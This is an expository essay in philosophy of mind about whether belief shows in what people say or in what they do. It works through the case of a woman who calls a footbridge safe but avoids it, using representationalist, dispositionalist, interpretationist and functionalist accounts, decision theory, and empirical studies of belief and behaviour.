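# Belief as what guides action: why stated views and conduct come apart

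## What it means to believe something

In the philosophy of mind, belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. The word does not imply doubt or long reflection, and most beliefs are mundane. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. We learn what other people believe by asking them and by watching what they do, and the two methods usually give the same result.

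What people say they believe sometimes doesn't match what they do. A woman works across the river from her house, and there is an old footbridge close to home. When a neighbour asks her whether it is safe, she says that it is. She has read the engineers' inspection report, has nothing to gain by misleading him, and feels no doubt. Yet every working day she takes the road bridge instead, a detour that adds twenty minutes to her walk and that she does not enjoy. Does she believe that the footbridge is safe, and should we judge by her answer or her route?

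Philosophers have given four main accounts of belief, and these would not all rely on the same evidence to settle her case. The accounts share some terms that need to be explained first.

### The vocabulary

A belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take other attitudes toward a proposition too. One person may believe that a bridge is safe, while another hopes that it is and a third doubts it. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* traces to Bertrand Russell. A belief can be mistaken in a way that a desire cannot. If the bridge collapses, someone who believed it was safe was mistaken, but someone who only wanted it to be safe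 was not.

A representation is an internal state that stands for how things are and can be correct or incorrect, as a pin on a map can be in the right or wrong place. A disposition is a readiness to act, think or feel in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water even while it is dry.

People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. A man who finds plaid ties hideous holds that opinion all year, though he thinks of it only when he sees one. The lasting state is a standing belief. The thought he has when he sees the tie is a judgement, a conscious, momentary act of concluding that something is true. When the woman answered her neighbour, she very probably judged that the bridge is safe. Whether she has the standing belief is still open. If she does, it should still be there the next morning when she reaches the turning for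 the footbridge. If a belief is a pattern of dispositions, a passing thought cannot be a belief. It is at most one effect that the pattern tends to produce, and a person might have the thought while lacking much of the rest of the pattern. This view conflicts with a common picture in which memory stores beliefs and a judgement is one of them brought out for use.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard treatment ties credence to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Credence explains some versions of the bridge case. If the woman's credence that the footbridge will hold is 0.99, she can sincerely call it safe and still refuse to risk her life on it every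 morning to save twenty minutes. Her behavior is harder to explain if she is equally confident that both bridges will hold and still walks round to the road bridge.

A person can be highly confident that something is true without believing it. Someone with a ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as open. The same person may simply believe that her son is at school, even though she is somewhat less confident of that.

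### Inner sentences and outward patterns

Most philosophers of mind lean toward representationalism, the view that a person believes something by having a representation of it in her mind. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, held that these representations are sentences in an inner language of thought. On his analysis, roughly, X believes that p if and only if X stands in a relation B to some mental representation S, and S means that p. B is defined by the role S plays in X's mind. S must be available as a premise in reasoning, and it must combine with desires to produce action. Fodor left the details of this role to scientific psychology. As shorthand, philosophers say that a sentence playing this role is in the "belief box".

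The analysis would fail if it applied to everything that people believe. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and no mind stores a sentence for each of these beliefs. Fodor therefore restricted the analysis to beliefs that play a part in a train of thought. A person's belief that no elephants live on Jupiter needs no inner sentence until the question comes up.

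Fred Dretske reached a representational view through biology. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnet's function is to indicate where the safe water is, and in that sense it represents something. Dretske did not think the bacteria have beliefs, because he held that belief requires an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. For both Fodor and Dretske, whether a person believes the bridge is safe depends on whether they have an internal state that has that meaning and plays the role of a belief.

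Dispositionalists start from how a person tends to act. Gilbert Ryle (1949) used an example close to the footbridge. To believe that the ice is dangerously thin, he wrote, is to say so without hesitation and to object when others deny it, but also "to be prone to skate warily, to shudder" and to warn other skaters. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, quotes the passage and develops it into a full theory. He argues that each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that we associate with it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants one, feel surprise if the shelf is empty, and conclude, if it comes up, that there is beer in the house. The cluster thus includes conscious experience and inference as well as behaviour. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a disposition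 to say the sentence silently to oneself and feel that it is true is not enough, because people can do that with a sentence they do not really understand. For Schwitzgebel, whether someone has a belief depends on how well her whole profile of dispositions fits the stereotype.

The standard objection to such views comes from Roderick Chisholm, who pointed out in 1957 that no belief produces behaviour by itself. A person who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep her dry, and wants to be dry. Any list of the behaviour that goes with a belief therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, which defeats the older dispositionalists' aim of translating all talk about the mind into talk about behaviour. Schwitzgebel does not attempt that translation, so he can accept Chisholm's point and excuse some departures from the behaviour expected of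 a believer. For example, a man who does not want to share his beer may not mention it to a guest, but we still think he believes it is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general principle separates excused departures from those that count against a belief, and relies on practised judgement to tell them apart.

### Rudolfo

Representationalists and dispositionalists usually agree about who believes what, because the people who fit the pattern also have the right internal states. To separate the two views, Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Two-Layer Metaphysics*, imagines Rudolfo, a visitor from Alpha Centauri who becomes a tax attorney. Rudolfo files his clients' forms by April 15. He says, and feels sincere in saying, that taxes are due on that date, and he grows anxious when a client is running late. If he hears that someone filed on April 1, he infers that they met the deadline. Schwitzgebel also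 stipulates that Rudolfo has the conscious experiences one would expect, so the only thing in doubt is the internal mechanism behind the pattern.

Schwitzgebel uses the example of Rudolfo, a diligent tax attorney who is not human, to argue against defining belief by internal structure. He says Rudolfo plainly believes that taxes are due on April 15. If we can tell this without dissecting or scanning him, then the right dispositions are enough, and the requirement about structure adds nothing. If we can't, then we don't know whether he has any beliefs about tax deadlines, which is contrary to common sense. If a scan did reveal the wrong structure, we would need a new word for what Rudolfo and human beings have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks the new word would be more useful than "belief", and would probably name what we meant by "belief" all along.

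The second option in the dilemma is easier to accept than it looks. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that the generalisations governing how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed determine what those relations are. Someone who thinks of belief in this way, as a kind of state that cognitive science investigates, can accept that outward conduct does not settle Rudolfo's case, just as chemists accept that a yellow metal may turn out not to be gold. But "belief" may then no longer refer to what we care about when we ask what a tax attorney believes.

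Schwitzgebel partly reconciles dispositionalism with representationalism. On his account, having the right pattern of dispositions is what makes it true that someone believes something, and an inner structure, which may differ between species, explains how the creature comes to have that pattern. In humans the structure might even be sentences in a language of thought, though he doubts it. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing and complains, among other things, that they cannot say which specific representation is the cause.

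Representationalists and Schwitzgebel can agree about Rudolfo, whose dispositions are all consistent, but the woman at the river is harder because her dispositions conflict. A representationalist may still hope that a fact about her inner states will settle whether she believes. For Schwitzgebel, a full description of her dispositions leaves nothing further to discover, and she may be somewhere between believing and not believing. His view has a weakness here too. Replying to a reader who described a man who knows the tax deadline and ignores it, he admitted to feeling the pull of the criticism that his talk of excuses and implicit conditions is "too hand-wavy".

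### Prediction and causal role

Daniel Dennett explained belief in terms of prediction. We can predict a diver's path from the laws of physics, and when an alarm clock will ring from what its makers designed it to do. To predict what people will do, we treat them as rational, work out what they ought to believe and want given their situation, and expect them to act accordingly. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the intentional stance, and claims that there is nothing more to believing a proposition than its being part of the interpretation that best predicts what one does. A lectern does not count as a believer on this view. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this would not improve our predictions, because we already knew it would not move.

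Dennett denies that this makes belief exist only in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman hears on the telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts at once that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the road, and if they know nothing of beliefs and desires, they miss a real pattern. Dennett allows that the pattern has gaps. When people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, we can't settle on a stable interpretation, and he thinks there may be no fact about exactly which belief they have.

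Donald Davidson's version centres on language. He imagined an observer among speakers of a completely unfamiliar language, who has to work out what their words mean and what they believe at the same time, from what they say and do in their surroundings. For Davidson, a believer is a being that such an observer could in principle interpret. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson hold that the overall interpretation that makes the best sense of everything a person says and does determines what that person believes.

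Functionalists, among them David Lewis and Brian Loar, define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, as one might define a hard drive by what it does for a computer, whatever its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four causal links that philosophers often treat as characteristic of belief:

- Reflecting on propositions one already believes tends to produce belief in what plainly follows from them.
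- Looking at something in good conditions tends to produce the belief that it is as it looks.
- Believing that an action will bring about something one wants tends to produce the intention to do it.
- Believing something tends, when conditions favour sincerity, to produce the assertion of it.

For a functionalist, whether a person believes something depends on whether they are in a state with the right causal role. Unlike most functionalists, Loar specified which causal links he meant, and he gave more weight to those with perception and intention than to those with reflection and assertion.

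Functionalism overlaps with the other accounts. Fodor was a functionalist about the relation B, and one can read dispositionalism as a form of functionalism that defines belief by its effects and not its causes.

### What each would look for at the river

To find out what the woman believes, an investigator who follows Fodor would want to know what representations she has stored and when she uses them. He might test whether she draws on *the bridge is safe* in unprompted reasoning, such as estimating how soon a friend who crosses by the footbridge will arrive. He would also check whether the state behind her answer plays any part in her choice of route. She may have the representation and never consult it when choosing, or she may have a second one that contradicts it.

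An investigator who shared Schwitzgebel's view would spend less time on mechanism and consider many more situations. He would ask whether she lets her son cross the bridge, whether she would be surprised to hear that it had collapsed, and what she feels when she stands on it. He would also look for excuses, such as a fear of heights or a former friend living at the far end whom she would rather not meet.

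Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that a bridge is safe but won't walk across it. A follower of Dennett would compare interpretations by how well they predict her behaviour. Perhaps she believes the bridge is safe but can't bear to see the water through the planks. Perhaps she believes it is dangerous but wants, without quite noticing, to sound sensible to her neighbour. If the council covers the planks with solid decking, we should expect her to cross if the first interpretation is right, and to keep avoiding the bridge if the second is.

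A functionalist would ask what state the inspection report produced in her and what state causes her detour. If the report changed what she tells her neighbour but not her route, her answer and her detour may come from different states. Loar's weighting would then favour the state behind the detour, while a functionalist who gave assertion more weight might choose the state behind her answer.

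## How a belief controls action, plans and evaluations

Philosophers tied belief to action long before anyone developed these four accounts. Until the mid-nineteenth century, they mostly described belief as something felt; for David Hume, it was an especially vivid idea. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain objected in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". As Engel (2005) recounts in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, Nicholas St. John Green then urged Bain's idea on the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group that included Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce remembered the definition as "that upon which a man is prepared to act", and said that pragmatism, the philosophy he founded, was scarcely more than a corollary of it.

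Peirce took belief to be a habit, but most habits are not beliefs. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first need not have any belief about doing so. Peirce thought that beliefs differ from other habits in being active in the imagination. Someone who believes that fire is dangerous will imagine jumping back when he imagines flames bursting out beside him. Beliefs also have a special connection with truth. In 1904 Peirce described believing something as having a settled habit of action that gets us what we want only if the belief is true. In *The Meaning of »Practical« Consequences* he repeated that to believe something is mainly to be "deliberately prepared" to let it guide one's actions, but he also asked how we know that belief is nothing more than this.

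Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, took up the idea in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* traces what he called his "pragmatist tendency" to Peirce and Bertrand Russell. His example was a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. If the caterpillar is poisonous, the chicken avoids an upset stomach, and if it is edible, the chicken misses a good dinner. Avoiding the caterpillar is therefore useful if and only if it is poisonous. Ramsey suggested that, for simple beliefs like this one, meeting this condition makes the chicken's state a belief that the caterpillar is poisonous.

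Ramsey, in *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript of 1929, compared a belief to a map "by which we steer". People with different destinations can use the same accurate map. Later philosophers developed this idea into Ramsey's Principle, which holds that a belief is true under exactly those conditions that guarantee the success of actions based on it, whatever the agent wants. Critics replied that the principle implies that every failed action results from a false belief, whereas a runner can miss her bus simply because she trips. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* defends the principle by arguing that most of the beliefs behind an action are implicit. On this view, the runner believes the pavement is even, though she never thinks about it.

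Richard Braithwaite, Ramsey's friend and editor, wrote in 1932 that to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act as if it were true. But what it means to act as if it will rain depends on whether one likes getting wet. Robert Stalnaker dealt with this in *Inquiry* (1984) by defining belief that P as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if P and one's other beliefs were true.

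Stalnaker defined desire to match his definition of belief. In the version that *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes, someone desires that P if he is disposed to do what would tend to make P true if his beliefs were correct. Because each definition depends on the other, an observer has to work out a person's beliefs and desires together. The philosopher Graham Oddie objects to the definition of desire by imagining a demon who plants a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on a radio within reach whenever he believes he can. By Stalnaker's definition, the man wants radios to be on, even if he sees nothing good about it. This is also a problem for the definition of belief, which relies on desire.

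### Action

Stalnaker's definition treats belief as all or nothing. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, wanted to know what it could mean to believe something to two-thirds of certainty, and his answer was that the degree of a belief is the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. The modern version of this idea uses utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, we take each way the world might be, multiply the agent's credence in it by the utility of acting in that way if it is so, and add up the results:

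EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is the action, s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in s. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She rates the trouble of carrying it at 1, whether or not it rains, and the trouble of getting wet at 10. Her credence that it will rain is p, and she is sure the umbrella would keep her dry.

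| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 | −10p |

She should carry the umbrella when 10p is greater than 1, that is, when her credence in rain exceeds 0.1. If her credence is 0.05, leaving it at home has an expected loss of only 0.5. If a forecast raises her credence to 0.3, the expected loss rises to 3 and she should take it. A further rise to 0.9 would not change what she does. Someone who sees her with the umbrella can therefore conclude only that her credence is above 0.1, and only if he knows the losses she assigns to each outcome. This limits how precisely anyone can infer credences from choices.

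The threshold depends on her desires and her other beliefs. If getting wet had a disutility of only 2 for her, she would need a credence above 0.5. If the disutility were still 10 but she thought the umbrella had only an even chance of keeping her dry, the threshold would be 0.2.

By the same arithmetic, a very small doubt could explain why the woman at the river takes the detour. Suppose a collapse while she was on the footbridge would be 100,000 times as bad for her as the detour. She should then take the road bridge as soon as her credence in a collapse exceeds one in 100,000, and she might not notice a doubt that small. Peirce used "full belief" for willingness to act on a proposition in "vital crises", and "opinion" for willingness to act on it only in minor matters. By his standard she may have only an opinion that the footbridge is safe. But if she takes similar risks elsewhere, for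 example by hurrying across busy roads to save a few seconds, a tiny doubt about the footbridge is a poor explanation of her detour.

### Plans

We rarely weigh every possible action. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that our intentions belong to larger plans, which we leave incomplete and fill in as we go. A woman who has decided to give a talk in Lyon still has to decide how to get there. Her beliefs help determine which options she considers. She thinks about the night train because she believes it goes to Lyon. She intends to speak at eleven and believes the only flight lands at noon, so she doesn't compare its price or comfort with the train's. Bratman called this a filter on which options are admissible. He also held that a plan should be consistent with the planner's beliefs, meaning that it could fully succeed if they were all true.

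Her belief about the flight thus rules it out before she starts comparing options. If she learned that the plane lands at nine, she would have to consider it. Suppose she then found that there was no flight, and came to believe that only the night train would get her there in time. If she still intended to give the talk but did not intend to take the train, she would be making a mistake. Merely guessing that the train was the only way would not commit her in this way.

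In the book chapter *Belief*, Brian Weatherson (2024) explains what it is to take something as given. His example is Sully, a fan of the Boston Red Sox, who remembers that they won baseball's World Series in 2004. Someone offers Sully a free choice between two bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year, while bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully considers two possibilities, that the Red Sox win this year and that they don't. B pays more if they win and the same if they lose, so he takes B. He does not consider whether some other team won in 2004. His friend Mack does consider this, because he wonders whether the Red Sox win was in 2005. Mack decides that 2004 is very likely, and also takes B because it will probably pay more.

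Sully and Mack make the same choice, but only Sully takes the 2004 result as given. Weatherson holds that a person believes something only if they would be disposed to take it as given in at least one possible decision. The woman at the river would meet this condition if she took the footbridge's safety as given when estimating a friend's arrival time, even if she didn't when choosing her own route.

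Weatherson thinks what people take as given normally changes with what is at stake, and that their beliefs change with it. He compares this to using a street directory in the car and a different map for a hike. If he is right, the woman may believe the bridge is safe while talking to her neighbour and stop believing it when she reaches the turning. Her answer and her route would both match what she believes at the time, but her belief would come and go several times a week. Weatherson admits he is much less confident of this view than of most of the claims in his book.

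### Evaluations

Beliefs about the facts also affect our evaluations (judgments about what is good, bad, required or blameworthy). They don't determine these judgments alone, but they can lead people with the same values to disagree. Two parents who care equally about their children's safety may disagree about whether a teacher should take the class across the footbridge, because only one of them believes the bridge is sound.

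Robert Wyer and Lee Goldberg studied this kind of influence in an experiment they published in 1970, which Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, describe in a review of research on belief and behaviour. Participants rated how likely it was that drug companies charge excessive prices (A), and that the federal government should control the size of the companies' profits (C). They also rated C on the supposition that A was true, and again on the supposition that it was false. Wyer and Goldberg predicted the rating of C from the others, using a rule of probability:

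P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

Suppose a participant rates A, the claim that prices are excessive, at 0.8. She rates government control at 0.9 if prices are excessive and at 0.3 if they are not. The formula predicts that her overall rating of government control will be (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78. If she then reads something that lowers her rating of A to 0.2, the prediction falls to 0.42. Another participant might want government control whatever the companies charge and rate it at 0.9 in both cases, so news about prices should not change her overall rating.

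The participants' ratings came close to the predictions, with standard errors of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and information that changed their views about A also changed their views about C. All the measures were answers to questions, so the experiment shows that people's reported evaluations follow their reported beliefs, but not that either affects what they do.

Regret depends on what we believe would have happened if we had acted differently. A man who left his umbrella at home and got soaked will regret leaving it if he thinks it would have kept him dry, but not if he thinks the wind would have wrecked it. Blame often depends on what we believe about other people's beliefs. A man whose flatmate took his umbrella will blame her more if he thinks she knew it was his than if he thinks she mistook it for her own.

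We are surprised when we find that something we believed is false. This requires no desire or decision, so surprise can reveal beliefs that we never have occasion to act on.

We can also learn what the woman at the river believes from how she evaluates other people's crossings. If she sees a neighbour push a pram across the footbridge and is not worried, that is evidence that she believes the bridge is safe and avoids it for some other reason.

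### Objections to the definition

Chisholm objected to the older dispositionalism on the grounds that people with the same belief act differently if they want different things. Stalnaker's definition allows for this because it includes desires. The desires we attribute to someone must also make sense of the rest of what he does. Without this condition, the definition might seem too easy to satisfy. If a man who says that it is about to rain goes out without an umbrella, we could always suppose that he likes getting wet. But we would not expect a man who likes getting wet to run for a doorway when the rain starts.

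The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong but wants to hide it. Stalnaker's definition can explain his silence, because he wants to stay alive and believes that speaking out would be fatal. In public, though, he may behave just like someone who approves of the purges. A dispositionalist can add that the two would behave differently if it became safe to speak, but may then have to keep adding conditions. One reply, which draws on the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, is that even good laws in physics often hold only if other things are equal, so we should not demand a complete list of conditions for belief.

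Schwitzgebel and other liberal dispositionalists also count private dispositions. The Muscovite feels disapproval and condemns the purges in silent speech. Engel suggests a similar change to Braithwaite's definition, so that a believer is disposed to have certain mental states and make certain inferences, as well as to act. This change also helps account for beliefs that have little practical use, such as an American homebody's belief that there is at least one church in Nice. However, it weakens the link between belief and action, because a belief must make some difference to a person's mind but that difference may never show in what they do.

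David Velleman, in *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), argued that states other than belief can also move us in the way the definition describes. A child pretending to be an elephant may act in ways that would suit his purposes if he were one, although he does not believe he is. Wishes can have a similar effect, as when a bowler leans to one side after letting go of the ball, as if to steer it. We might reply that the child simply wants to behave like an elephant and has beliefs about how elephants behave. Velleman thought this makes the child too detached from his game, as if he were working out what an elephant would do next.

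A better reply relies on the words "whatever they are" in Stalnaker's definition, which refer to a person's desires. A child pretending to be an elephant acts on what he imagines for the purposes of the game, but when he is hungry he asks for a sandwich, and he doesn't worry about fitting through the door. If he really believed that he was an elephant, we would expect the belief to affect these things too. The same test helps distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it.

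This reply leaves out the relation between belief and truth, which Velleman thought essential. Rima Basu's essay *Belief* illustrates it with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a shopper round a grocery store and lists what is in his cart. If something is on her list but not in the cart, she has to correct the list. We are likewise supposed to revise a belief that doesn't fit the facts, whereas the child doesn't have to give up his game when he sees himself in a mirror. A definition that mentions only the effects of belief misses this difference. Functionalists can include it because they also define a belief by its causes, including the evidence that leads a person to form it or give it up.

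Dennett described a different kind of problem case in his 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. A designer of chess programs had said of a rival program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no rule or sentence to that effect. The early queen moves resulted from its rules working together. Dennett used the case to argue that something can have a belief without storing a representation of it. Fodor can answer that his theory covers only beliefs that play a part in a train of thought, and no thought about bringing the queen out early occurs anywhere in the program's computations.

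The program's behaviour seems to fit Stalnaker's definition, if we are willing to say that it wants to win. It plays in a way that would help it win if bringing the queen out early were a good idea. But it has no separate state that a programmer could change to correct this one mistake. He would have to change the rules that produce it, and that would probably affect other parts of the program's play. A person who reads an engineers' report, by contrast, can change her mind about one bridge without changing her mind about much else. So if we say that the program believes it should bring its queen out early, we are describing a tendency in its play, not a distinct state that guides it.

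### When someone acts against a belief they still hold

People sometimes act against a belief they still hold. A man may say that smoking is ruining his lungs and then light a cigarette. At least four explanations of this are consistent with his believing what he says.

- He may have a competing desire. He enjoys smoking so much that he thinks it is worth the damage.
- He may be weak-willed. He judges that, all things considered, he ought not to smoke this cigarette, and smokes it anyway.
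- He may have slipped into a habit. He gave up yesterday, and today he reaches for the packet while thinking about something else.
- He may not know the means. He wants to stop but has no idea how to go about it.

We can often tell which explanation is right from what else the smoker thinks and does. If smoking seems worth it to him, he has no reason to regret this cigarette. If he is weak-willed, he probably will regret it, and he may warn his daughter never to start. His evaluations still follow his belief, though his action does not. The expected-utility formula wrongly predicts what he will do if we use the values he endorses on reflection. If he lit the cigarette without thinking, he will put it out when he notices. Bratman illustrates this kind of lapse with someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but may go into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle and ride past it. If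 the smoker doesn't know how to stop, telling him about a treatment may change what he does, but it would make little difference to a man who is happy to keep smoking.

Some of these explanations fit the woman at the river better than others. She is very unlikely to be ignorant of the means, since the footbridge is close to her home. A slip might explain one detour, but if she knowingly takes the road bridge every day, we need another explanation.

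### How often beliefs affect behaviour

Granados Samayoa and Albarracín found that the link between a particular belief and behaviour is usually weak. They report an average correlation of 0.17 across all kinds of behaviour, from a study that combined many meta-analyses. This means that differences in belief account for about 3% of the variation in what people do. The average was 0.11 for health behaviour and 0.07 for environmental behaviour. The two researchers treat beliefs as judgements of probability stored in the mind. They did not want to define belief as a disposition to act, because that would assume the connection they were trying to study.

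These figures count against the idea that each belief leads to its own typical behaviour. They fit Stalnaker's definition, because people who share a belief may differ in what they want, what else they believe and what they can do. For example, whether people follow health advice depends mainly on their access to health services.

Granados Samayoa and Albarracín argue that a belief affects behaviour only if the person draws a practical conclusion from it. Someone who believes that vaccines save lives may infer that vaccination is good, and then decide to get vaccinated. Someone else may accept the same fact and never think about what to do. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín expect a belief to have more influence when fewer steps lead from it to an intention. In their comparison, the average correlation with behaviour was 0.12 for beliefs that something exists, such as God or a conspiracy; 0.12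 for beliefs about what something is like, such as that a vaccine is safe; and 0.30 for beliefs about outcomes, such as that getting vaccinated will protect one's family.

This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from two meta-analyses, one on recycling and one on condom use. The condom meta-analysis also multiplied each belief by how much the person valued the outcome, so its correlation of 0.34 partly reflects people's desires. Experiments that try to change beliefs are a better test of whether beliefs cause behaviour. Programmes that teach people that their abilities can improve have had almost no effect on what they do, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.04. Motivational interviewing, in which people confront the outcomes of their behaviour, had a larger effect, with a single estimate of 0.19. But motivational interviewing also does more than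 change beliefs.

The researchers also think that people are more likely to draw practical conclusions when they have something to decide. They asked people what they expected from a COVID-19 booster and whether they intended to get one, then asked four months later who had done so. Expectations predicted vaccination among people with stronger initial intentions, but not significantly among those with weaker ones. The researchers did not assign people their intentions, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result. Thinking carefully about whether something is true is not always enough to change behaviour. In a study of headlines, prompting people to consider accuracy made them much better at telling true headlines from false ones, but had only a small effect on which ones they shared.

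Granados Samayoa and Albarracín also predict that distraction will interfere more with a long chain of reasoning than with a short one, though they know of no study that has tested this directly.

An evaluation can also outlast the belief that led to it. In other experiments by the same researchers, participants read false headlines about invented things, such as a chemical called TSF that supposedly causes anxiety. Some then read a correction, while others read a new claim that pointed the other way, such as that TSF lowers the price of goods. The new claim offset the headline more than the correction did if participants had judged only whether the headline was accurate, or had received no instructions. But if they had already decided whether TSF was good or bad, the new claim did not change their attitude. The researchers suggest that people can store an evaluation or an intention separately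 from the belief behind it, and later act on it without going back to that belief. Similarly, the woman at the river may have chosen the road bridge years ago, when the footbridge was in poor repair, and the engineers' report may have changed her belief without leading her to reconsider her route.

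## What an agent does when it answers a question about its beliefs

When her neighbour asked whether the footbridge was safe, the woman at the river thought about the bridge and said yes. If he had asked whether she believed it was safe, she would probably have thought about the bridge again instead of examining her own mind, even though that question seems to be about her.

### From the question to the sentence

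In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a survey question into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. The same division applies when someone answers a neighbour's question in conversation.

The woman first has to work out what he means. A bridge may be safe enough for one crossing but not for two a day over many years, and she may say yes to one question and no to the other. Then she recalls what she knows about its safety. The engineers' report will come to mind, because she has read it and it deals with safety. The creak of a loose plank may not come to mind at her garden gate, even if it does whenever she reaches the turning. If she has considered the matter before, she may just remember her conclusion. Otherwise she has to weigh what she has recalled and form a view on the spot.

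She also has to express her judgement in words or numbers, and these can change her answer. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked about a thousand German adults how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". For some the scale ran from 0 to 10, and for others from −5 to 5. On the first scale 34% chose one of the six lowest points, but on the second only 13% did. Respondents apparently took 0 on the first scale to mean a lack of success and −5 on the second to mean failure. The two groups are very unlikely to have differed that much in what they believed about their lives.

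People sometimes say more than they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she knows what doctors do. Stalnaker held that at some stage she half believes it, because she can rule out some, but not all, of the possibilities the sentence excludes. Adults who repeat a scientific claim they can't explain are in a similar position. Speakers also adjust their answers to their listeners, to be polite or to show which side they are on.

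### Looking at the world to find out what one believes

Gareth Evans gave the best-known account of the judgement step in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans wrote that someone who is asked "Do you think there will be a third world war?" must attend to the same "outward phenomena" as if the question were "Will there be a third world war?" Philosophers call belief transparent because the person looks through the belief, as through a window, to what it is about.

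Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that transparency matters because believing something commits us to its truth. He described a patient in therapy who becomes convinced, on her analyst's evidence, that she believes her brother betrayed her. But when she thinks about her brother, she finds no reason to think that he did. She may be right about what she believes, but she has learned it as she might learn what a stranger believes. Moran thought that someone who could know her beliefs only in this way would be estranged from herself and less than fully rational.

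Alex Byrne turned Evans's remark into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. To follow it, a person considers whether p is true and, if she concludes that it is, concludes that she believes it. The rule works even when she is wrong about p. A woman who mistakes a neighbour's sprinkler for rain does believe that it is raining. Byrne thinks this explains why we usually know our own beliefs better than other people's. In Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, he extends the account to other mental states, including intentions.

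Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, objects that the method may create the belief it is supposed to discover. Suppose someone asks a woman whether she believes it is raining, and she has no view. She looks out of the window, sees rain and says yes. Her answer is true when she gives it, but it would have been false when she heard the question. Gertler compares Byrne's rule with a rule for finding out whether your toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them and, if you can, believe that they are. This always gives the right answer, but you can't use it to find out whether your toes were already wiggling.

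The method does better with claims people have never considered but would agree to at once, such as that there are no bicycles on the moon. They can work this out from what they already know about the moon. But they must not look anything up, or they may report something they have only just learned. Gertler imagines a diner facing a mirrored wall. Her companion asks whether she can see in the mirror who is sitting behind her. If she turns round to look, she can no longer answer the question he asked.

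Gertler concludes that we have to look inward to find out what we believe. A defender of transparency could reply that someone thinking about bicycles on the moon is not attending to her own mind. Gertler agrees that this person need not think of her evidence as hers, but says she must still separate what she already knew from what is new. An interviewer who wants to know what people believed before the interview should therefore keep them from gathering new evidence.

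This precaution would not help with Gertler's other main example. Nick grew up believing that spilled salt brings bad luck unless one throws a pinch over one's shoulder. He now knows this is a superstition and says so. Yet he feels doom whenever he spills salt, and he has to throw the pinch. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he even spills salt on purpose and doesn't throw the pinch. Gertler thinks he still believes that spilled salt is unlucky, and that he won't discover this by considering the evidence about salt. He could discover it by imagining the grains falling and noticing his dread. He might then say, "Spilling salt does not bring bad luck, but I believe that it does." Philosophers have found sentences of this form paradoxical since G. E. Moore drew attention to them, but Gertler points out that people in therapy often say such things.

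Byrne suggested to Gertler that Nick really believes salt is harmless. Gertler replies that he may believe both this and its opposite. Her argument requires only that the method fail to detect one of these beliefs. But if Nick's dread and ritual are just habit, his answer leaves out none of his beliefs. The woman at the river could try the same exercise by imagining her first few steps on the planks.

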